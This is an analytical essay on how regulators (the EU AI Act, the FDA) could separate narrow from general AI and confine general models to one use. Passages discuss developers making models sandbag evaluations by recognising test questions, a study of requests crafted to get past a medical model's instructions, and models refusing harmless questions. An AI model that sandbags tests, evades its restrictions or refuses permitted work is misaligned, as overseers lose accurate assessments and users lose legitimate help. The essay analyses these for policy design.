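A score also depends on how often a system must succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 problems that most people find easy. One problem is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The problems come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers sampled six answers to each problem.

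They then calculated three scores. The most generous is the chance that at least one of 16 answers, four to each variant, is right. The ordinary score is the chance that a single answer is right. The strictest is the chance that all 16 are right.

| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single answer right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
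| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The EU AI Act sets no pass mark for performing tasks "competently". If the mark were 80%, which models counted as competent at these problems would depend on how the same answers were scored. All five would pass on the generous measure. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would fail on single answers, and those two and Claude Opus 5.5 would fail on the strict measure.

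Most of the failures don't come from a missing ability. When one of the 12 best models gave any wrong answer in a group of four variants, it usually got three of them right every time and made errors only on the fourth. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

The strict measure may be too strict for a law. In the final set of problems, people were right 91% of the time on a single attempt, and Kelly and colleagues didn't test them on repeated attempts or variants. If a person's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. A legislator who required near-perfect consistency could therefore define a category that excludes most people as well as most models. The single-answer score seems the fairest of the three for judging how broad a model is, since that is how people normally use a chatbot, though a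 hospital choosing software might reasonably want the strict one.

Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models struggle with different problems. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but were good at counting objects, which the models did poorly. Across 19 kinds of problem, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). This is a problem for the 2021 metric, because if an evaluator ranks problems by how hard people find them, a model will seem to fail easy problems and solve hard ones. It will then look more specialised than it would if the ranking were based on other models' results.

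### Where would a threshold go?

The threshold between narrow and general AI would have to be much lower than one for human-level intelligence. On the ten-domain scale, recognising speech is worth 4 points out of 100, so even a perfect transcription model would score only a little more than that. GPT-4 scored 27 in 2023, and few people would have called it narrow. A threshold of 10, 15 or 20 would classify both models sensibly.

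This gap is the best argument for measuring generality, because the exact threshold matters little if hardly any products score near it. But nobody has published enough scores to show that the gap is empty, and a small language model could easily fall inside it. Its classification could then depend on whether the threshold was 10 or 20, and there is no scientific reason to prefer either.

A regulator could instead count a system as general if it scores above some minimum in, say, five of the ten domains. GPT-4 scored above zero in six and GPT-5 in nine, while a transcription model would do so in one or two. This is still a form of task counting, but the list is short and wasn't written to suit a particular company.

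Scales based on human abilities will miss breadth of other kinds. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems already have some abilities that people lack. A protein model would score close to zero on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, no matter how many different things it could do with proteins. That is the right result if breadth within one science doesn't count. A regulator who thinks it should count would have to add biological problems to the test.

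### Who runs the test, and what happens when models outgrow it?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade systems themselves and publish their own estimates. That suits a scientific debate, but a company's legal duties can't depend on which grader's estimate is used. Burnell and colleagues want private test problems and an independent body to audit both the tests and the results. A regulator could appoint such a body and accept only its score.

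It would also have to specify the software and tools used with the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. This seems right for a product, but a model that developers can build into many products would then have many scores.

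Benchmarks also become outdated. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, rebuilt its index because the leading models had similar scores near the top. The best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. If a statute had set a threshold of 60 on that index, every leading model would have dropped out of the statute's category when the index was rebuilt.

A test that becomes too easy is a less serious problem for measuring generality than for measuring capability, because it can still distinguish the best models from a transcription model even when it no longer distinguishes them from one another. The general scales should also last longer than an ordinary benchmark, because the demand levels describe the problems themselves. Evaluators can add harder problems at the top without changing what level 3 means. A law could refer to a dated version of the test and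 require the regulator to show that any new version classifies a set of reference models the same way.

### Could a developer fail on purpose?

A developer that wanted to avoid the duties of a general-purpose model could try to score badly, and it might not need to cheat to do so. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and Kelly and colleagues found that it had a large effect on consistency. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 67.6% of the time at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one. Refusals also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than four percentage points, even though the questions were harmless.

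The regulator could deal with differences in settings by counting the best result anyone obtains with options available to customers. It could also use the developer's claims as evidence, as the FDA does when it decides what a medical product is for. OpenAI has published GPT-6 Astra's results on mathematics, programming and office work, so it would be hard for the company to argue that the model can do only one of them.

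Secret underperformance is harder to deal with. A developer could train a model to recognise test questions and answer them badly. Private questions and fresh variants would make this more difficult. They would also make it harder for companies to raise their scores by training on the test, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions.

Breadth is probably harder to hide than a dangerous skill. A developer can conceal an ability it never means to sell, but it earns nothing from a letter-writing function that customers can't find. If a model fails to write letters in the test but writes them for paying users a month later, the regulator can test it again. This check works less well if the developer sells access to a few business customers under confidential contracts, because the regulator may not learn what they use the model for.

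### Placing the eight test systems

Only one of the eight test systems has a published result on the scales discussed here. The right-hand column gives a judgement based on what each system does, assuming a low threshold on the ten-domain scale, such as 15 points.

| System | Published result | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% on single answers in Humanity's First Exam | General, by a wide margin |
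| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None found | General |
| Small language model | None found | Uncertain; depends on the threshold and on how often it must succeed |
| Speech transcription model | None found; speech recognition is worth 4 points | Narrow |
| WeatherNext | None found; no domain covers forecasting | Narrow |
| Protein or genome model | None found; no domain covers biological sequences | Narrow, unless the regulator adds biological problems |
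| ChatGPT Health | None found for the health feature | General, because it works inside ordinary chats |
| UpDoc's diabetes software | None found | Narrow as a product, though the model inside is probably general |

The scales handle the transcription model better than task counting does, because it gets the same few points however many subjects its users talk about. They don't settle whether the small language model is general. It may write a decent summary on one attempt and a poor one on the next, and the legislator has to decide whether that counts as an ability.

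## Can a general model be confined to one use?

A company can build a narrow product around a general model, but making the model itself narrow is much harder. The most dependable method so far is to let the model handle the conversation while ordinary code makes the decisions, as UpDoc does in its diabetes software. If the product does only one thing, its label is accurate, and a regulator can test it for that purpose without deciding whether the model inside is general.

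### Terms of use and instructions

The simplest restriction is a line in the terms of use, such as OpenAI's 2025 rule against medical advice. Such a rule does not by itself change what ChatGPT answers. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms if it notices, but it is unlikely to ban someone for asking about a rash.

A developer can also write instructions that the model receives before every conversation, such as "discuss only insulin". Writing them takes minutes, and they often work. But the model processes the instructions as text, along with whatever the user types, so they make some answers less likely without ruling any out.

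Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how well instructions restrained two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. Under two rules based on FDA guidance, the model could only support a health care professional, and its advice must not replace or direct that person's judgement. They also told it that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

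The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties, first for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and finally one designed to get past the rules. They ran each scenario five times per model, so each model gave 25 answers to each type of request. They repeated the experiment with 48 examples from FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The table gives the share of answers that would count as medical device output under FDA's criteria.

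| Request | Instructions | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Rules, with or without examples | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Designed to get past the rules | Rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Designed to get past the rules | Rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The examples made no overall difference in emergencies. GPT-4 broke the rules in every emergency, even without a special request.

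The 2024 preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* describes such answers as violations of FDA's requirements. The published version describes them only as "device-like", which is fairer because the guidance isn't binding and neither company offered its model for this use.

Breaking the rules was also often right. GPT-4 recommended epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone for opioid overdose, both standard treatments that a bystander can give. A model that strictly followed the instructions would have withheld that advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat.

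The instructions were also probably harder to follow than most, because they required the models to apply FDA's distinction between device and non-device software, which lawyers argue about. An instruction to discuss only one patient's insulin plan would be clearer. Weissman and colleagues accept that different instructions might have worked better.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Both models are several generations old, so the percentages can't be applied to GPT-6.2 Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and FDA has relaxed the guidance behind the rules. According to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), many tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. The emergency answers would probably still count as device-like, because FDA has kept urgent decisions outside the exemption. A regulator could still use the method by giving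 a current model a permitted use, repeatedly asking it for something else and counting how often it complies.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the user's message before the main model receives it or the answer before the user receives it. It works even when the main model fails to follow its instructions. Weissman and colleagues seem to have observed a filter working. In four of the preventive care conversations, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice, and an apology quickly replaced the text.

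A filter can let off-topic messages through or block legitimate ones, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a diabetes assistant receives a million messages, of which 2% are off-topic, and its filter blocks 95% of the off-topic messages and 3% of the legitimate ones. The filter then lets 1,000 off-topic messages through and blocks 29,400 legitimate ones, which make up about 60% of all the messages it blocks.

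This problem is worse in medicine because medical subjects are connected. Foot problems are a common complication of diabetes, so a question about a sore foot can be relevant in an insulin app even though it looks off-topic. A filter that could detect the connection would itself need a good deal of medical knowledge.

Determined users can sometimes get past both instructions and filters. Both are also part of the product, not the trained network, so someone who downloads an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it without them.

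### Fixed program logic: UpDoc

UpDoc avoids much of this problem by leaving very little for the language model to decide. The software has a web portal for the doctor, a phone app for the patient, and a cloud service with separate parts for conversation and clinical calculations. In the portal, the doctor chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the target for blood sugar. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking. The cloud service calculates the insulin instructions from the doctor's settings, as FDA explains in its decision summary.

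Suppose a patient's morning readings have been around 160, above a target range of 80 to 130. The conversation service collects the readings, and the clinical service compares them with the target. If enough days have passed since the last increase, the clinical service raises the dose by the amount in the doctor's plan, and the app tells the patient. Unless the doctor sets a different limit, a single adjustment can't exceed 20%.

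The software handles symptoms just as rigidly. UpDoc states that it does not interpret or diagnose them, in a summary published with the clearance letter (FDA, 2025). If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The doctor supervises by setting the plan and reviewing the patient's records, and repeated dose reductions also trigger a review. But FDA describes no step at which the doctor approves each new dose, so day-to-day protection comes mostly from the fixed rules.

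FDA could review this product much as it reviews any other narrow device. UpDoc compared its software with d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients operate with a keypad, and submitted software, cybersecurity and usability test results. It did no clinical testing for the application. FDA also approved a plan for future changes, such as new insulins, more languages and other ways of entering data. UpDoc can make these changes without a new application if the software passes every test and the dosing logic remains deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. This condition prevents UpDoc from using the plan to let the language model choose doses.

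Fixed logic doesn't remove every risk the model poses. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the main danger is now a wrongly recorded fact rather than an invented dose. If a patient says "one-fourteen" and the model records 140, the program will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. A confirmation screen would catch some of these errors. FDA requires data imported from other sources under the change plan to match manually entered values exactly, but its decision summary gives no error rate for data recorded during the conversation.

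### Has FDA authorised a generative AI device?

FDA does not mention a language model in the decision summary or the clearance letter. UpDoc (2026) reported the use of one when it announced the clearance six months later, in June.

This seems to conflict with two official statements. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June that FDA did not appear to have authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The first is easy to explain because UpDoc had not yet made its announcement, and a reader of FDA's documents would not have known about the model. But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same thing in September.

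The most likely explanation is still that fixed code sets the dose. Officially, UpDoc is a drug dose calculator and the chat is only a way to enter data and receive instructions, so FDA has not authorised a product in which generative AI performs the medical function.

UpDoc's announcement may also have referred to a newer clearance that FDA had not yet published. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics could not tell whether UpDoc meant such a clearance or the December one, but McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) connects the announcement with the December clearance. FDA may also have no reliable way to count such products. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) quotes the agency as planning to "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that contain foundation models, which suggests that it didn't yet do so consistently.

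UpDoc's description of its product is also broader than the clearance. The FDA cleared software that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. In its June announcement, the company described a platform that adjusts medications, facilitates lab orders and coordinates care teams, with AI agents that complete tasks "autonomously" for doctors. Some of these may be administrative functions that need no clearance, so UpDoc may not have gone beyond its label, but the announcement does show how scope creep could begin.

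In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. Steptoe expects later companies to give the model "a little more of the decision" with each product they bring to FDA. A company that confines a model with program code can loosen the code later and may have commercial reasons to. FDA's main protection is that a major change in a device's intended use requires a new application.

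### Fine-tuning and training on one task

Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the permitted task. This usually makes the model better at that task and can teach it to decline others, but much of what it learned before remains. Wang and colleagues therefore count a fine-tuned model as general. A company that fine-tunes a model will rarely do enough training to become its provider under the EU's rule for modified models.

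A developer who wants a model that can do only one task could train a new one on just that task. This works in some fields, such as weather forecasting. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found an artificial task for which it fails.

In their experiment, a network receives a string of zeros and ones. In each of four basic tasks, it must determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even, and it has to learn which positions those are. The combined task is to do the same for all sixteen positions together. The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the five tasks and 40 on the combined task alone.

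| Training | Networks that learned the combined task |
|---|---|
| All five tasks, in equal shares | 27 of 40 |
| The combined task only | 0 of 40 |

The networks with mixed training did better even though only a fifth of their examples showed the combined task. Each group had up to two billion examples, and the networks that succeeded usually needed fewer than 200 million.

This is probably because the basic tasks act as steps. A network that has learned all four only needs to combine four answers, whereas a network trained only on the combined task must find all sixteen positions at once. Partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy, because even with fifteen of the positions it can do no better than guess at random.

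If real skills are built in the same way, a developer may have to train a broad model to get a good narrow one. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in practice. They note that self-driving cars work without training on a library of text. The effect seems more plausible for a medical chatbot, because it has to understand ordinary speech before it can understand a patient.

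### Distillation and removing unwanted skills

A developer that needs a broad model first can then use distillation to transfer one skill to a smaller model, or pruning to remove the other skills. Pruning means deleting parts of the network, usually those that contribute least to the task, and then retraining the rest.

Pruning a network to remove one skill is hard when other skills use the same neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two groups of tasks, then tried to remove one skill by deleting as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the other. A little further training could often restore some of the unwanted skill along with the wanted one, because the two shared neurons. The amount of overlap depended on the random numbers used to start training, so a developer couldn't assume that a method that worked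 on one network would work on the next.

They had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty that shrinks groups of connections towards zero unless the task needs them. They could then delete more neurons, and could not recover the unwanted skill at all. This is the most encouraging result for narrowing a model permanently, but it comes from very small networks.

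The researchers also tried to specialise a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning followed by retraining worked better than distillation or training a new model. After moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had evidently not found a separate set of "Python neurons" to keep.

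A regulator would need to know whether the smaller model had lost its other skills, but Michaud and colleagues measured only how well it predicted Python code. Python files contain comments in English, so a model trained on them probably keeps some ability to write ordinary prose.

Listing what to remove is also hard. FDA notes that the training data for generative models is often so large that developers can't know everything in it, and they may not know every skill the model learned from it either. Other skills have to stay because the app needs them. An insulin app, for example, must understand "I skipped lunch because of a meeting", which takes a broad command of ordinary language.

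Michaud and colleagues leave open whether strong narrow models are possible in every field. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to copy the ones it needs, but if the model's abilities all come from a single general method of reasoning, a narrow version may never be as good.

### What confinement costs

Tighter confinement usually means more refusals. UpDoc, by design, may lock out a patient who mentions a mild headache that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, and tell them to seek medical attention. This caution is sensible for insulin, because a new symptom can be a warning sign and a wrong dose increase can injure someone, but it would make an app for general health questions nearly useless. General assistants also refuse some harmless requests, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Google's test of easy problems.

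Delegates at the British AI Airlock workshop feared that people who get no answer from a confined product might ask an unrestricted chatbot instead. The refusal would then move the question from a product the regulator has examined to one it has not. If the regulator counted only how often a product answers questions outside its scope, it would reward companies for refusing too much, so it should also measure how often the product refuses questions within its scope.

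Companies that build on someone else's model also risk the supplier updating or withdrawing it. Instructions and filters that worked with the old model may work differently with the new one. Innolitics cites reports from 2024 that UpDoc's technology used several suppliers' models, including GPT-4. FDA does not name the model inside the cleared product, and the change plan doesn't list replacing the model among the permitted changes. UpDoc would have to judge whether a replacement could significantly affect safety and, if so, ask FDA for a new clearance.

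FDA has suggested that suppliers could give it confidential information about their models, which it would consult when reviewing products built on them. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who compares this to the way makers of gel capsules share their ingredients with FDA but not with drug companies. The scheme would be voluntary, and a supplier with few medical customers might not take part. A device company could instead run its own fixed copy of an open model. It would control the updates but would have to repeat its tests to adopt improvements.

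### What failure rate could a regulator accept?

No regulator can check every possible conversation before a product goes on sale. According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, FDA has made this point about language models. FDA's 2026 discussion paper proposes testing whether a device stays in scope, but such a test needs a pass mark.

The number of tests limits how low that mark can be. If a product passes n independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even if GPT-4 had followed the rules in all 25 emergencies, its true failure rate could have been as high as 11%. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble those real users ask, which is least likely for users trying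 to get past the restrictions.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If a clinic's 1,000 patients each used an app once a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 37 failures a year. If 300 million people each asked a general chatbot one health question a week, the same rate would produce 30,000 failures a week.

Regulators shouldn't set the same maximum rate for every kind of failure, because some failures are harmless. An insulin app that writes a birthday poem has left its intended use but harms nobody, so a failure rate of a few percent would be tolerable for departures like that. If the app recommended a dose to someone with type 1 diabetes, whom UpDoc's label excludes, one mistake could be fatal. Testing the model's answers is unlikely to give enough assurance against such a mistake. Regulators could reasonably require that fixed code control the dose, as it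 does in UpDoc, and set a separate limit on how often the model passes wrong information to that code.

Requiring perfect confinement would also hold AI to a stricter standard than bile-duct stents, which stayed on the market despite off-label use in arteries. A fair rule might hold the developer responsible for failures ordinary users run into, and treat someone who works hard to defeat the restrictions more like a doctor who knowingly uses a device off-label. The developer would still have to fix weaknesses it learns about, particularly once a way around the restrictions becomes widely known.

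## How does the EU AI Act treat a system with no single intended purpose?

The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties that apply whatever people use the models for. It also applies stricter rules to any AI system, narrow or general, intended for a use the Act treats as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire. A general assistant has no single intended purpose, so the law has to specify whose intention counts. Under Article 25, a company that gives the assistant a high-risk use can become responsible for it, but the European Commission's draft guidelines would often hold the developer responsible from the start.

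### Two sets of rules

A developer whose model counts as general-purpose under Article 3(63) must comply with the rules for such models even if nobody uses the model for anything sensitive. The high-risk rules apply to systems, not models. Under Recital 100 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a product built on a general-purpose model is a general-purpose AI system if the model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. This description covers ChatGPT but not UpDoc's diabetes app.

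The Act's rules for high-risk systems and its rules for general-purpose models can apply separately or together. A program trained only to rank CVs falls under the high-risk rules alone. If a company builds a similar program on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI has duties for the model and the company has duties for the program. A simple spell-checker falls under neither set of rules.

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Regulators look for the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Like EU medical device law, the definition leaves out what the company knows about actual use. Article 3(13) separately covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is by definition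 outside the intended purpose.

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways:

- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Many medical devices are high-risk for this reason.
- Its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

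The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and robust. The provider also needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, providers do this check themselves.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a person to assess. The compliance company Secure Privacy points out that the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants is almost certainly profiling, since it evaluates people using their personal data.

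### The dispute over an exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal relied on intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose AI. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticised the proposal for assuming that one company places a system on the market and is responsible for it. That assumption fits a CV-ranking program but not a model that hundreds of companies build on.

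In November 2021, Slovenia, then chairing the meetings of EU governments, proposed that supplying a general-purpose system should not by itself bring it under the Act. Whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would be responsible instead. Supporters of an exemption argued that a developer can't assess the risks of uses it doesn't know about. An employer using the system for hiring knows which jobs it is filling and who will check the results, but the developer doesn't. Rules written for hiring would also burden a model that most customers used to draft emails.

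Opponents of an exemption replied that the developer chose the training data and is often the only company able to correct a fault in the model. A small firm building on the model may lack the access or money to find out whether the model treats women and men differently. An exemption would let the largest companies pass their responsibility to their customers by contract.

Both sides had a point, because the developer and the customer each know things the other doesn't. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared, EU governments agreed on a compromise that would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, unless the developer had excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. The European Parliament then proposed duties for foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties in late 2023 and favoured codes of conduct instead. The final Act has a separate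 chapter on general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts, and still regulates systems by purpose.

### An employer ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer with 400 applications for ten jobs licenses a general AI assistant and sends it the job description and the CVs with a standard prompt. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers nearly the same case and concludes that the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, assuming the assistant wasn't already high-risk.

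The conclusion follows from Article 25(1)(c), which applies to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk, and which expressly covers general-purpose systems. The retailer meets this condition by using the assistant for hiring, even though it hasn't retrained the model or altered its code. By contrast, whether a company becomes the provider of a model it has modified depends on how much training compute the modification used.

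The developer then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the retailer comply. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official online text with the 2026 changes, requires it to supply:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- information about known limitations and the ways the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing.

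The retailer could use this help to learn, for example, that the assistant sometimes invents qualifications, or to test whether changing only an applicant's name changes the ranking.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this list in July and made breaches punishable by fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher of the two applies to large companies.

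The developer has no duty to help the retailer if it has "clearly specified", for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the retailer does so anyway, it still becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, but it has no claim under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs to meet them.

Article 25(4) might still help the retailer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model or system for it to agree in writing on the necessary information and access. It makes no exception for uses the supplier forbids, though a developer that has banned hiring decisions is unlikely to sign an agreement about them. Its exemption for free, open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models, so Moonshot would seem to need a written agreement with any company that builds a hiring tool for the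 EU market on Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it may never learn that the company exists.

### Was the assistant high-risk already?

CERRE's conclusion holds only if the assistant was not high-risk when the retailer licensed it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cast doubt on this. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including those uses. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking CVs with a leading assistant is.

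The Commission also thinks a sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. For example, a provider can't forbid hiring decisions in its terms while its advertisements show a recruiter using the system to rank candidates. It must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

DLA Piper (2026) sets out a different approach, in which the user defines a general-purpose system's intended purpose by deciding its specific use. The firm then turns to paragraph 12 for clarification. Under the firm's approach, the retailer is the provider. If the intended purpose instead depends on how the developer presents the system, and the assistant was already high-risk, the developer is the provider and the retailer is only a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its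 work. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee the system.

Combining Article 25 with the draft guidelines gives these results:

| How the developer presents the assistant | Provider of the high-risk system | Does the developer owe the retailer help under Article 25(2)? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any task, with no exclusions | The developer | No, because the developer must comply itself |
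| High-risk uses forbidden in the terms but promoted in advertising | The developer | No, because the developer must comply itself |
| High-risk uses clearly forbidden in all materials, including by adaptation | The retailer | No |
| Not for high-risk use as supplied, but customers may adapt it if they take on the provider's duties | The retailer | Yes |

The duty to help applies only in the last row. A developer of a general assistant can avoid both the high-risk rules and the duty to help by consistently forbidding high-risk uses, and most developers will probably be tempted to do so. That would largely defeat the changes Parliament and the Council made in July, which specified what developers must hand over and added fines. Lawmakers can hardly have intended those changes for a duty that would rarely apply to general-purpose systems.

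Paragraph 12 would also be hard to apply strictly because, if an assistant offered for every purpose is high-risk, its developer must assess it for hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and every other use in Annex III. The FDA avoided that problem with lasers by requiring a company to name a specific use and supply evidence for it. The Commission's approach may have a similar effect, because a developer that wants to serve employers would have to name hiring as a use and assess the assistant for it.

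The European Commission says it published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after an initial deadline had passed in February (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. It is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, although the law firm PLMJ expects supervisory authorities to take them into account.

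### When the rules apply

The retailer has no high-risk duties under the Act yet. The 2026 changes postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
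| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The standards may still be late. European Parliament Research notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the retailer starts using its ranking tool in 2026, it could argue that it may keep using the tool after December 2027 without a conformity assessment. That argument gets weaker each time the developer replaces the model behind the assistant. However, CERRE considers a vendor whose new model greatly changes the accuracy of a hiring system's predictions, and finds that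 even this isn't clearly a "substantial modification", the kind of change that requires a new assessment. That depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update.

### A general model inside a medical device

A medical device that contains AI must satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board issued joint guidance on how the two laws fit together. An AI device is high-risk under the Act if medical device law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to examine it. This generally includes devices in Class IIa and above. Most Class I devices are not high-risk. Being high-risk under the Act does not move a device into a higher medical class.

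UpDoc's software would almost certainly be high-risk in the EU, because software that guides treatment is normally at least Class IIa. UpDoc would have the duties of both a device manufacturer and a high-risk provider. It would also need a written agreement with the language model's developer about information and technical access. The high-risk rules for products would not apply to a scribe that stayed in Class I, even if it used the same language model.

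Under the amended Article 43, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need two separate approvals. The joint guidance also lets the manufacturer keep one set of technical documentation. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product law already protects people well enough that parts of the AI Act need not apply.

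This arrangement could change. The July amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where products are regulated mainly by their own safety law, but left medical devices where they were. In a separate bill in December 2025, the European Commission (2025) had proposed moving medical devices there too. If that bill passes as proposed, most of the Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to medical devices.

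A general chatbot is harder to classify. The product route in Article 6(1) applies to medical software only if medical device law covers it, and that law has its own definition of intended purpose. If OpenAI sold ChatGPT Health in the EU and its label, instructions and advertising consistently denied any medical purpose, the software might not be a medical device. It would then not be high-risk as a medical product, no matter how many people used it to interpret their symptoms. The Commission can't change this through guidelines on the AI Act. The assistant could therefore be high-risk because an employer might use it for hiring, even if patients' use of it for diagnosis didn't make it so.

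The classification also affects who supervises the product. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. It has no such exclusive role for medical devices, so national authorities would become involved if a chatbot's health feature were found to be one.

A hospital's combination of AI systems can also become riskier without anyone changing a system's purpose. CERRE describes four AI systems that pass information along a surgical pathway. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and two others use its score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its provider had planned for such updates, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now means something different, so the two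 other systems may work less well even though nobody has changed them.

### Do the two sets of rules remove the need for a sharp line?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses, which makes the line between narrow and general models less important. An employer who ranks applicants with a small distilled model still has to comply with the high-risk rules, even if the model falls just outside the general-purpose category. If the Commission wrongly treats a transcription model as general-purpose, its developer has extra paperwork, but the rules for a court that uses the model stay the same.

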